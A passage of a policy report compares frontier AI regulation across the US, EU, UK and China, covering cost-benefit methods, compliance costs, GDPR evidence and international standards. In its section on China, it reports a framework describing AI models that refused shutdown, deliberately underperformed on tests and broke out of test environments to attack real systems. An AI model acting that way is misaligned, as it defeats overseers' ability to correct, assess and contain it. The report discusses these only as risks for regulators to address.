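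The new American laws may eventually allow a better test. Their main duties apply only to frontier developers above a revenue threshold, so researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it, before and after the laws take effect. Those companies would be similar in most other ways. But there may be only three or four such companies, and one that expects to cross the threshold soon might start complying early.

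## How should safety be weighed against innovation and other aims?

A government that banned every frontier model would do well if judged only on safety, but its citizens would miss out on new medicines, cheaper software and better defences against hackers. Legislators have to decide how much of one aim to give up for another, and it helps to know first which aims conflict.

### Which aims conflict?

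Besides safety, governments usually want innovation, protection of people's rights, competition between companies, openness and national security. Openness can mean letting anyone download and modify a model, or disclosing how a company built it.

Some conflicts between safety and other aims are hard to avoid. If a company publishes a model's weights, small firms and researchers can build on the model without asking permission, but the company can't withdraw it if it turns out to help attackers. Identity checks stop criminals from using a coding model anonymously, but they reduce honest users' privacy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the think tank CSIS, reports that the US government blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The order may have kept the models from hostile governments, but it also kept them from security teams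 in allied countries.

Other measures serve several aims at once. Protecting a model from thieves makes misuse less likely, keeps the technology from rival states and preserves the company's investment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested from experts, makes a similar argument for disclosure. If developers published their safety practices and outsiders verified them, careful companies would be better protected in lawsuits and customers could make better choices.

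The California experts describe such rules as a move towards the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot improve one aim without worsening another. A country that hasn't reached the frontier can still improve at least one aim without worsening the rest. Once it gets there, any further gain in safety worsens another aim, and legislators need a way to choose between them.

### Three ways to choose

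Suppose a country is considering three regimes. Under the light regime, companies publish a framework and nobody checks it. Under the audited regime, they also undergo yearly independent audits. Under the licensing regime, a government agency must approve each model before release. Officials produce these estimates, all of them invented:

| | Light | Audited | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic gains from AI per year | $100 billion | $96 billion | $80 billion |
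| Everyday harm, such as fraud, per year | $10 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance per year of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Safety score out of 100 | 30 | 70 | 95 |
| Innovation score out of 100 | 90 | 75 | 40 |

All three regimes are on the Pareto frontier for safety and innovation, because each safer regime has a lower innovation score. A fourth regime that required long reports nobody read might score 35 for safety and 60 for innovation. Officials could reject it immediately, because the audited regime scores higher on both.

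**Cost-benefit analysis** converts every effect into money and favours the option with the largest net benefit. Leaving catastrophes aside, the light regime is worth $90 billion a year, the audited regime $89 billion and licensing $75 billion. Officials then multiply the cost of a catastrophe by its probability under each regime, which gives expected losses of $10 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion. Subtracting these losses puts the audited regime first, at $84 billion.

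But this result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well:

| Chance of catastrophe | Light | Audited | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the estimate | $89 billion | $88.5 billion | $74.75 billion |
| As estimated | $80 billion | $84 billion | $72.5 billion |
| Ten times the estimate | −$10 billion | $39 billion | $50 billion |

Each regime comes out ahead in one row of the table. A tenfold error in the risk estimates is quite possible, since the human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study of cyberattacks sometimes differed by more than that. The cost of a catastrophe is just as uncertain. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, which would put a million deaths at $13 trillion, but there is no agreed dollar value for human extinction. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that, under some assumptions about extreme outcomes,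 the expected loss has no upper limit, so a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

**Weighted scoring** avoids putting a price on rights or lives. Officials score each option on each aim, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. With equal weights, the light regime scores 60, the audited regime 72.5 and licensing 67.5. The light regime scores highest if safety has less than about 27 percent of the total weight, and licensing does if safety has more than about 58 percent. Officials can therefore see how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. However, a high score for innovation can make up for a very poor one for safety.

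**A minimum safety level** prevents that. Officials reject any regime below the minimum and choose among the rest on their other merits. A minimum of 30 lets the light regime win. A minimum of 60 rules it out, and the audited regime then wins on innovation. A minimum of 80 leaves only licensing.

A minimum can also lead officials to a compromise that weighted scoring would never select. If the audited regime had scored 60 for safety and 65 for innovation, one of the other two regimes would have had a higher total whatever the weights, but the audited regime would still win with a minimum safety score of 60. A minimum is crude near the cutoff, though, because it rejects a regime that scores 59 for safety no matter how much good it would do.

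For frontier AI, it seems sensible to set a minimum standard of protection against catastrophic risks and use cost-benefit analysis for everyday harms, much as American nuclear regulators separate "adequate protection" from further improvements. Economic gains could not then justify an intolerable danger, and officials would assign monetary values mainly where they had data. They would still need to estimate the catastrophic risk well enough to know whether a regime met the minimum.

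### Estimates of compliance costs

The best-known estimates of what it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act are among the least relevant to frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. The researchers who produced the 17 percent figure say it is an upper limit, for a high-risk system from a company that had none of the required practices in place. A hospital supplier that already keeps careful records would pay much less.

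The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the yearly cost of the rules for high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million across the EU, plus about €100 million for verification. It estimates that applying the rules without harmonised standards would raise these costs by 34 percent (€68 million to €204 million).

The 34 percent comes from a survey with 44 responses. It matches the average if the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57 percent. The Commission also expected to save companies €223 million a year by dropping a duty to train staff about AI. That estimate assumes a cost of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies, and it makes up at least half of the total savings the Commission claimed for its changes to the Act.

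The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more relevant estimate of what the European Parliament's draft requirements would cost the developer of a large general-purpose model. The non-profit, which supports stricter AI rules, assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months or more on internal tests, and added the costs of outside evaluators, documentation and quality management. It estimated the cost of compliance at 1.34 percent of the investment for a model that cost €61 million to build, and 0.07 percent, or about €1.4 million, for one that cost €2 billion.

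The final law differs from that draft, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the largest developers can afford testing and paperwork. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage similarly judged the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though not free of problems.

There is less information about the American state laws. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The estimates were based on a June 2025 version of the bill, which was stricter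 than the final law.

Language models are a doubtful source for such numbers. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried the same method on a proposed federal reporting rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours and Claude 1,140, while the official figure works out at about 333 hours per company. Official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million.

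These figures all leave out safeguards and delay, which may be the largest costs. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, waiting 60 days for a licence would cost its developer $300 million. California and New York don't require a licence, so the cost of delay is mainly an argument against licensing and has little bearing on the laws now in force.

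### Evidence from data protection law

The closest case that has been tested is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. They found that the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 percent relative to deals in US ventures, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

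In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less, which helps separate the law's effect from other changes in the European economy. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms.

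These figures can overstate Europe's loss if investors moved their money across the Atlantic. Suppose each side had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe would then have 18 percent fewer deals than the United States, although it had lost only 10 percent of its own. The figures can also understate the loss, because the American comparison group includes companies that serve Europeans and are therefore covered by the GDPR. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names the lack of a good control group as one of the main difficulties in this field.

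Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, while new releases fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy. Johnson's review did find some objective improvements in privacy, and its published version (Johnson, 2024) describes the evidence on innovation as "more mixed" than the evidence of harm to companies.

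This research is good evidence that broad rules can hurt small companies, but much weaker evidence about frontier developers. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) reports that profits fell by 8 percent at companies exposed to the GDPR, and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Studies that count deals also treat a $10 billion investment the same as a $1 million one. That matters for AI because very large deals make up about 73 percent of all the money invested, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026).

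The American laws should cause less of this harm because their main duties apply only to the largest developers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* counts about five to eight such companies under SB 53. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, objects in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) that new companies build on the large developers' models and could face some of the costs indirectly. Engine expects SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty, though less than the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

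### Studies of AI rules

There is still little research on AI rules themselves. In a February 2026 survey by the industry group ACT, 58 percent of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed a launch, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. Average yearly losses ranged from €94,000 to €322,000 per company. These are companies' own estimates, and the AI Act doesn't apply to products sold only in the UK. Researchers who studied whether the Act's announcement affected healthcare AI found no lasting change in device approvals or in most of their other data. But companies might react differently to a rule in force than to an announcement.

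*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which one company supplies an AI model, others build products on it, and each chooses how much to spend on safety. In this market, a minimum safety level for the finished products never reduces safety spending, but it can raise or lower profits and public welfare. This is because competing companies may spend heavily on safety without gaining any customers from each other, while extra spending by the supplier can benefit them all. A minimum that is too strict might drive the supplier out of the market. The mathematical model can't determine how strict is too strict for a real company, but it does explain why the same rule might help one market and damage another.

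### Evidence on benefits

Rules in other industries have prevented many deaths. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades, without making cars unaffordable or less useful. Aviation safety has improved even more. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulation doesn't explain all of this improvement, since engines, navigation and pilot training also got better, but air travel grew enormously under some of the strictest safety rules of any industry.

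These examples show that a strictly regulated industry can thrive, but they are weaker evidence about what AI rules would achieve. Engineers could test seat belts in crashes, and each belt protected the person who wore it. The California experts acknowledge that people can't opt out of AI's effects on society in the same way, and that AI is harder to regulate within one state's borders than cars or buildings.

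Regulation might also help AI companies win the trust of customers and investors. In a 2023 survey of Californians, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to financial start-ups in a British "sandbox", where a regulator supervises trials of new products. Their funding rose by 15 percent, and they became 50 percent more likely to raise money.

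This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that strict rules attract investment, because a sandbox offers companies help and flexibility as well as supervision. In the same paper's survey evidence, 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but that evidence concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

There is better evidence that rules encourage work on safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, reports that staff often cite current or expected laws to get money for this work. A manager who might refuse to fund an ethical project may agree to one the company needs to sell its product in Europe.

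Rules can also speed up the development of safety technology. In 1970, the US Congress required new cars to emit about 90 percent less of several pollutants. Carmakers said they could not meet the deadline, and the government gave them more time, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters that removed much of the pollution. AI regulators could similarly require safeguards that companies don't yet know how to build. They would need a way to measure whether the safeguards work, and no test for AI is as simple as an exhaust test.

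### The case against burdensome rules

The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies in their race with China. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration wants one light national law to replace the states' various rules.

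The GDPR studies support part of this case. They show that compliance can be expensive for small companies, and having to follow many different state laws would add to the expense. The case is weaker against laws that apply only to a handful of very large developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also disputes the argument about foreign competition. It cites a game-theory model of five powers, including the United States and China, in which minimal regulation was never best for consumers and strict regulation was best when foreign competition was high. But this result depends on the model's assumptions, and governments may care about military power as well as consumers.

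The administration has also found some models too dangerous to leave alone. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, officials considered requiring a government review before release, but their June order made it voluntary. That month they also blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. CSIS observes that the deregulatory approach "has its limits". Companies might reasonably prefer a rule they could plan for to a sudden order like the one blocking foreigners' access.

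Meta made a different objection when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back both frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that build on it. The point about scope is partly legal, and a company can accept the Act's safety aims while objecting to how officials interpret them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, which suggests that a company of Meta's size can afford to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

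### Proportionality and uncertainty

EU law handles such disputes through the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it. The AI Act applies this principle by placing the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems. The Commission's staff used similar reasoning to defend postponing the rules for high-risk systems. They accepted that people would wait longer for better protection of their rights, but judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely costly.

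The principle is useful because officials must explain why a milder rule would not be enough, but it gives them no method for comparing the two sides. The staff quantified what the delay would save companies but not the harm people might suffer during it, so it is hard to check whether the balance was right.

Bommasani and colleagues emphasize the danger of waiting more. They point to the Stern Review of climate change, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent of global output a year, while doing nothing could cost between 5 and 20 percent. Governments could therefore justify acting before they knew exactly how bad the damage would be. Bommasani and colleagues are unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI are right, but say that if they are, the consequences of inaction are extremely serious.

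The comparison with climate change is imperfect because economists had physical models of the climate and a measurable cause, whereas nobody has an equally good model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The experts' proposals for gathering evidence allow for this. They are fairly cheap, so they are easy to justify even if the risk turns out to be small, but they help less if a catastrophe could happen before the evidence arrives.

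### Can catastrophic risk be traded at all?

Some people reject trading catastrophic risk for economic gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a conditional ban. One reason is that nobody could compensate the victims or reverse the mistake. Another is that a few companies would be taking the risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it.

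Critics reply that no useful technology has zero risk, and that waiting can cause deaths too. Suppose advanced AI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year. A ten-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths. If the AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, so a delay that removed that risk would be worthwhile. If the chance were only 0.1 percent, the expected toll would be 8 million, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

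People who reject such trades could answer that extinction is a different kind of loss from deaths caused by a disease, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. But in practice even they need to say how small a risk must be before development can go ahead. Their position then becomes a minimum safety level, much higher than most governments would choose and with no exception for economic benefits.

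## Could countries and companies share one standard of adequacy?

A government can apply a minimum safety level to every model sold within its borders. But if a company elsewhere publishes a dangerous model under weaker rules, attackers can download it and use it against that country anyway. This is a good reason for governments to want a common standard. They could share anything from a list of definitions to full acceptance of each other's approvals, with each row of this table needing more agreement than the one above it:

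| What countries share | What they have to agree on | What an evaluator could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What terms such as "loss of control" mean | Compare two frameworks without confusing their terms |
| Required steps | What every company must do, such as assessing risks before release | Check whether each company took the steps |
| Test methods | How to run a test and report the result | Compare the scores of different models |
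| A minimum level of safety | How much risk is too much | Reject a framework for the same reason anywhere |
| Recognition of assessments | Whether foreign assessors are competent, honest and strict enough | Rely on an assessment made abroad |

Vocabulary can also complicate a shared standard. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so a Chinese document on "AI safety" may cover politically sensitive content as well as catastrophes.

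Recognition needs the most agreement because a country would have to accept someone else's limit as well as someone else's work. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company with a coding model, has cut its risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack to 0.5 in 1,000 per year. It would pass in a country with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and fail in one with a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the stricter country had to recognise the other's approval, it would have to accept a risk above its own limit.

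### What nine Western frameworks share

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI as they stood in June 2026: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four measures appeared in all nine. Developers must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks.

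The nine texts are weaker evidence of broad agreement than they appear, because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Two of the American bills had not passed, and California's governor had vetoed another. A company can also carry out any of the shared measures badly, and CSIS calls them a minimum common denominator.

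Company frameworks follow a similar pattern. Most include threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities, but Bengio and colleagues found that companies differ in how often they test, how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or just pause work on it.

The laws differ most in what they cover. CSIS identifies four differences of scope:

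| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, and auditors in Illinois | Developers, with light duties for companies that modify a model |
| Model size | More than 10^26 calculations in training, with the main duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | More than 10^25 calculations, or a smaller model that the regulator designates |
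| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to people's rights |
| How bad the harm must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Can include one death, serious disruption of infrastructure, or serious environmental damage |

The last row somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the American figures define a catastrophe, while the European list defines a "serious incident", which a company has to report. A closer comparison would use the EU's definition of systemic risk.

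The difference in model size thresholds has clearer consequences. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. That is almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, although Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the duties began. None of the three American laws treats it as a frontier model. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026 and three above the higher one. An evaluator could correctly report that a company complies with the law in California but breaks it in Europe with the same model and safeguards.

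### Where China fits

None of the nine frameworks is Chinese. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary guidance, like NIST's framework in the United States, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn it into binding standards much faster. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both measures resemble the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which none of the newer American bills copied.

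The Chinese framework also covers issues that Western frameworks for frontier AI mostly leave out, such as falling demand for human labour. China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control political content. A company could therefore improve its standing in China by censoring its model, which would not help it under the EU's Code and might count against it in a human rights index.

China's standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework makes promoting innovation the top priority but states that AI must always remain under human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse on tests, and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. American and European regulators worry about the same behaviour, but they are less likely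 to agree with the framework that it is a safety risk when some countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

A framework from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, is much closer to those of Western companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's work as building on global best practices. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control, and large-scale persuasion or manipulation. The EU's Code also covers manipulation, but the American state laws don't.

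The laboratory has used the framework to test models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that none had crossed a red line in any of seven areas, or even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. That result is now well out of date. In August 2026, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's own monitoring platform. Concordia, which publishes the newsletter, runs the platform separately from the framework, so this doesn't prove that the models crossed the laboratory's red lines.

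This framework differs most from Western companies' frameworks in that no company has to follow it. Z.ai, which had no framework of its own in the summer of 2026, has since helped Concordia write a companion for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The companion is general guidance and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything, but evaluators can now ask whether the company follows advice it helped write.

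### Common instruments so far

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through their Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire on topics such as how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published answers by the end of that April.

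These answers let an evaluator compare how companies describe their practices in reply to identical questions, which is useful because the companies' own frameworks are organised so differently. But the OECD publishes the answers without verifying or scoring them, so an evaluator can't tell from them whether a company does what it describes or how much risk remains. A short answer could also mean that the practice is weak or that the policy team had little time to describe it.

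A network of national AI institutes has started to work on test methods. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. An evaluator unaware of this who compared two countries' scores might have concluded that the models differed when only the test methods did.

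The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. Good common methods would let evaluators compare models, but someone would still have to decide what score is too dangerous and whether a company's safeguards are good enough. China isn't a member but has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates to February 2025.

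Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would include China because Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
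- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Evaluators can't yet compare anyone against this list because it contains no thresholds, tests or deadlines. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The government is therefore asking other countries to support checks that British law doesn't yet require.

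*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The signs that they would give it are mixed. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control, which is almost exactly Britain's position. But President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow development as fearmongering.

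China supports common standards in principle. Its 2024 plan for international cooperation backed "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks", as *AI Safety in China #17* records. The dispute is mostly about who would write them. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reports that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards, and it is unlikely to adopt methods from a network it doesn't belong to.

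### How finance and aviation grade their members

Countries already grade each other in fields other than AI. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends experts from several countries to review each member. The experts give the member two sets of grades. One covers technical compliance, meaning whether the member's laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations. The other covers effectiveness, meaning whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as keeping criminals from hiding behind companies.

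A country can have adequate laws that don't work well in practice. In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force reported that 52 percent of the countries it had assessed had the laws they needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent were effective at preventing the misuse of companies. A single combined grade would have hidden this gap. AI evaluators could also grade laws and effectiveness separately, because a country might have an excellent law on frontier models and nobody able to check a safety case. Effectiveness is still difficult to grade, because reviewers rely partly on counts of investigations and convictions, which can rise without any fall in money laundering.

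The task force can also put a country with serious weaknesses on a "grey list". Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing cut a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Penalties this large make governments take the reviews seriously and encourage them to pass laws just before the reviewers arrive.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines, including their laws and the training of their inspectors. Countries also act on their own judgments. In 2021 the United States found that Mexico's regulator no longer met ICAO's standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes until 2023. An AI equivalent might stop a company from launching new models abroad until its home regulator could supervise it properly.

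Aviation also has the best-developed system of mutual recognition. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, as long as the requirements behind the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards. This saves much repeated work, but it can spread one regulator's mistake to others. Regulators around the world largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a dangerous flaw in its flight controls. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. It could do this because recognising a certificate had not taken away its power to ground the aircraft.

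The Basel bank rules are a warning about letting companies measure their own risk. They require banks to hold capital in proportion to how risky their assets are, and they let large banks estimate that risk with their own models. In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent could have reported anything from about 8 to 12 percent. Some of this variation came from honest disagreement. But Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' models understated how often borrowers would default, while the banks charged those borrowers higher interest, which suggests they knew the real risk.

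The committee's grades would not have revealed this, because they mainly cover whether a country's rules match the Basel text. A common limit on AI risk would have the same weakness if each developer estimated its own risk. The differences could be much larger, because estimates of AI risk are much rougher.

As a partial remedy, the committee agreed in 2017 that a bank must count its risk as at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives, even if its own estimate is lower. AI regulators could copy this. If a standard test implied a risk of 0.2 catastrophes per year without safeguards, a company could use its own analysis to lower that figure to 0.145 but no further. However, bank regulators have decades of data on loans, and no AI test yet comes close to supporting such a formula.

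### The case for one standard

The strongest argument for a shared standard is that catastrophic risks cross borders. Suppose nine countries require safeguards that stop 95 percent of attackers and a tenth requires none. If a company publishes an equally capable model without safeguards in the tenth country, attackers everywhere can use it, so the other nine countries get little protection from their rules.

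It is less clear that companies would move to escape strict rules. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe no matter where the developer is based, so relocating wouldn't help a company that wanted European customers. A company could withhold a product from Europe, and *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) notes that some have threatened to delay launches there. The race to the laxest rules is therefore a more serious problem for downloadable models than for models a company runs on its own computers.

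A common standard would also avoid duplicate work. If six countries each required a $3 million audit, a company would pay $18 million. If they shared one $4 million audit and each added a $500,000 local check, it would pay $7 million. The largest developers could easily afford either, but audits also use scarce specialists, and sharing one would free five of the six teams to examine other companies.

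Separate documents can create confusion as well as expense. OpenAI had both an older framework and one it wrote for California's law, which made the dispute over the newer one harder for outsiders to follow.

### The case against

Countries have different risk tolerances, often for good reasons. A country with very few doctors might accept a medical chatbot that makes more mistakes than a Swiss regulator would allow, because many patients there would otherwise get no advice. This is a convincing argument for local rules on harms that stay local, but a much less convincing one for pandemics, since a country that tolerates a higher risk of a pandemic imposes that risk on its neighbours.

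A single standard may also suit some developers much better than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion that Z.ai helped to write, explains why capability thresholds don't transfer well to open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block accounts and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability triggers for open-weight models.

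Under the earlier limit of 0.01 catastrophes per year, a company whose safeguards remove 95 percent of the risk could release a model with an unprotected risk of up to 0.2. A company releasing an open-weight model whose remaining safeguards remove only 20 percent could accept an unprotected risk of no more than 0.0125, one-sixteenth as much. A single capability threshold would therefore be too strict for the first company or too lenient for the second. A single limit on residual risk would treat them consistently, but nobody can measure residual risk well.

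Tse and colleagues also emphasise that a badly designed standard could limit the benefits of open-weight models. Researchers use open weights to study how models work, hospitals can run them without sending out patients' data, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt them. Their framework omits loss of control from its list of risks because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. This omission is questionable because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

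Governments might also agree on methods that turn out to be poor. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. An international treaty based on today's tests could require companies to keep using them long after they stop being informative. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute plans to develop best practice with companies first and let it inform formal standards later.

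Variety in standards has some value. If every country uses the same test and it misses 30 percent of dangerous models, every country misses the same 30 percent. If countries used three independent tests that each missed 30 percent, only 2.7 percent of dangerous models would get past all three. Real tests are less independent than this, since a model that can detect one test may be able to detect the others. Prović, an official at the EU's AI Office, also argues that governments can learn from each other's approaches as long as they compare results.

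### A shared minimum with local additions

Most of these objections are to a uniform standard and have less force against a shared minimum that each country can add to. California, New York and Illinois are a small test of such a minimum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* concludes that the three states' common template has in effect become a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. Illinois added yearly audits and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns without contradicting the other two laws, and Californians will also benefit if an Illinois auditor finds a problem.

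The template has also held standards down. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which California's milder law became the benchmark and other states' bills moved towards it. New York gave up a stricter law in the process. The three states require some of the same steps but have no common limit on risk.

An international minimum would need to avoid both problems. Aviation has a useful rule that a country departing from an ICAO standard must notify the organisation of the difference. If AI regulators did the same, an evaluator could see which countries had added to the minimum and which had fallen short of it. Countries would also need to keep the right to block an AI model that another country had approved, as China blocked the 737 MAX.

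Governments could probably agree on parts of a minimum standard soon. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*, reports that 22 countries called in September 2026 for mandatory checks before a model's launch, independent assessment and sharing of information about serious incidents. The call included no common rules or penalties. Independent assessment will be harder to make binding, because American legislators have often removed it from their bills.

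Incident reporting looks like the best place to start. The EU and the three American states already require it in some form, Britain wants it in the Manchester Compact, and the United States and China have agreed to a channel for it. Governments would still have to settle what counts as an incident, since California's definition is so narrow. But they could do that without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and the reports would give them better evidence for setting a limit later.
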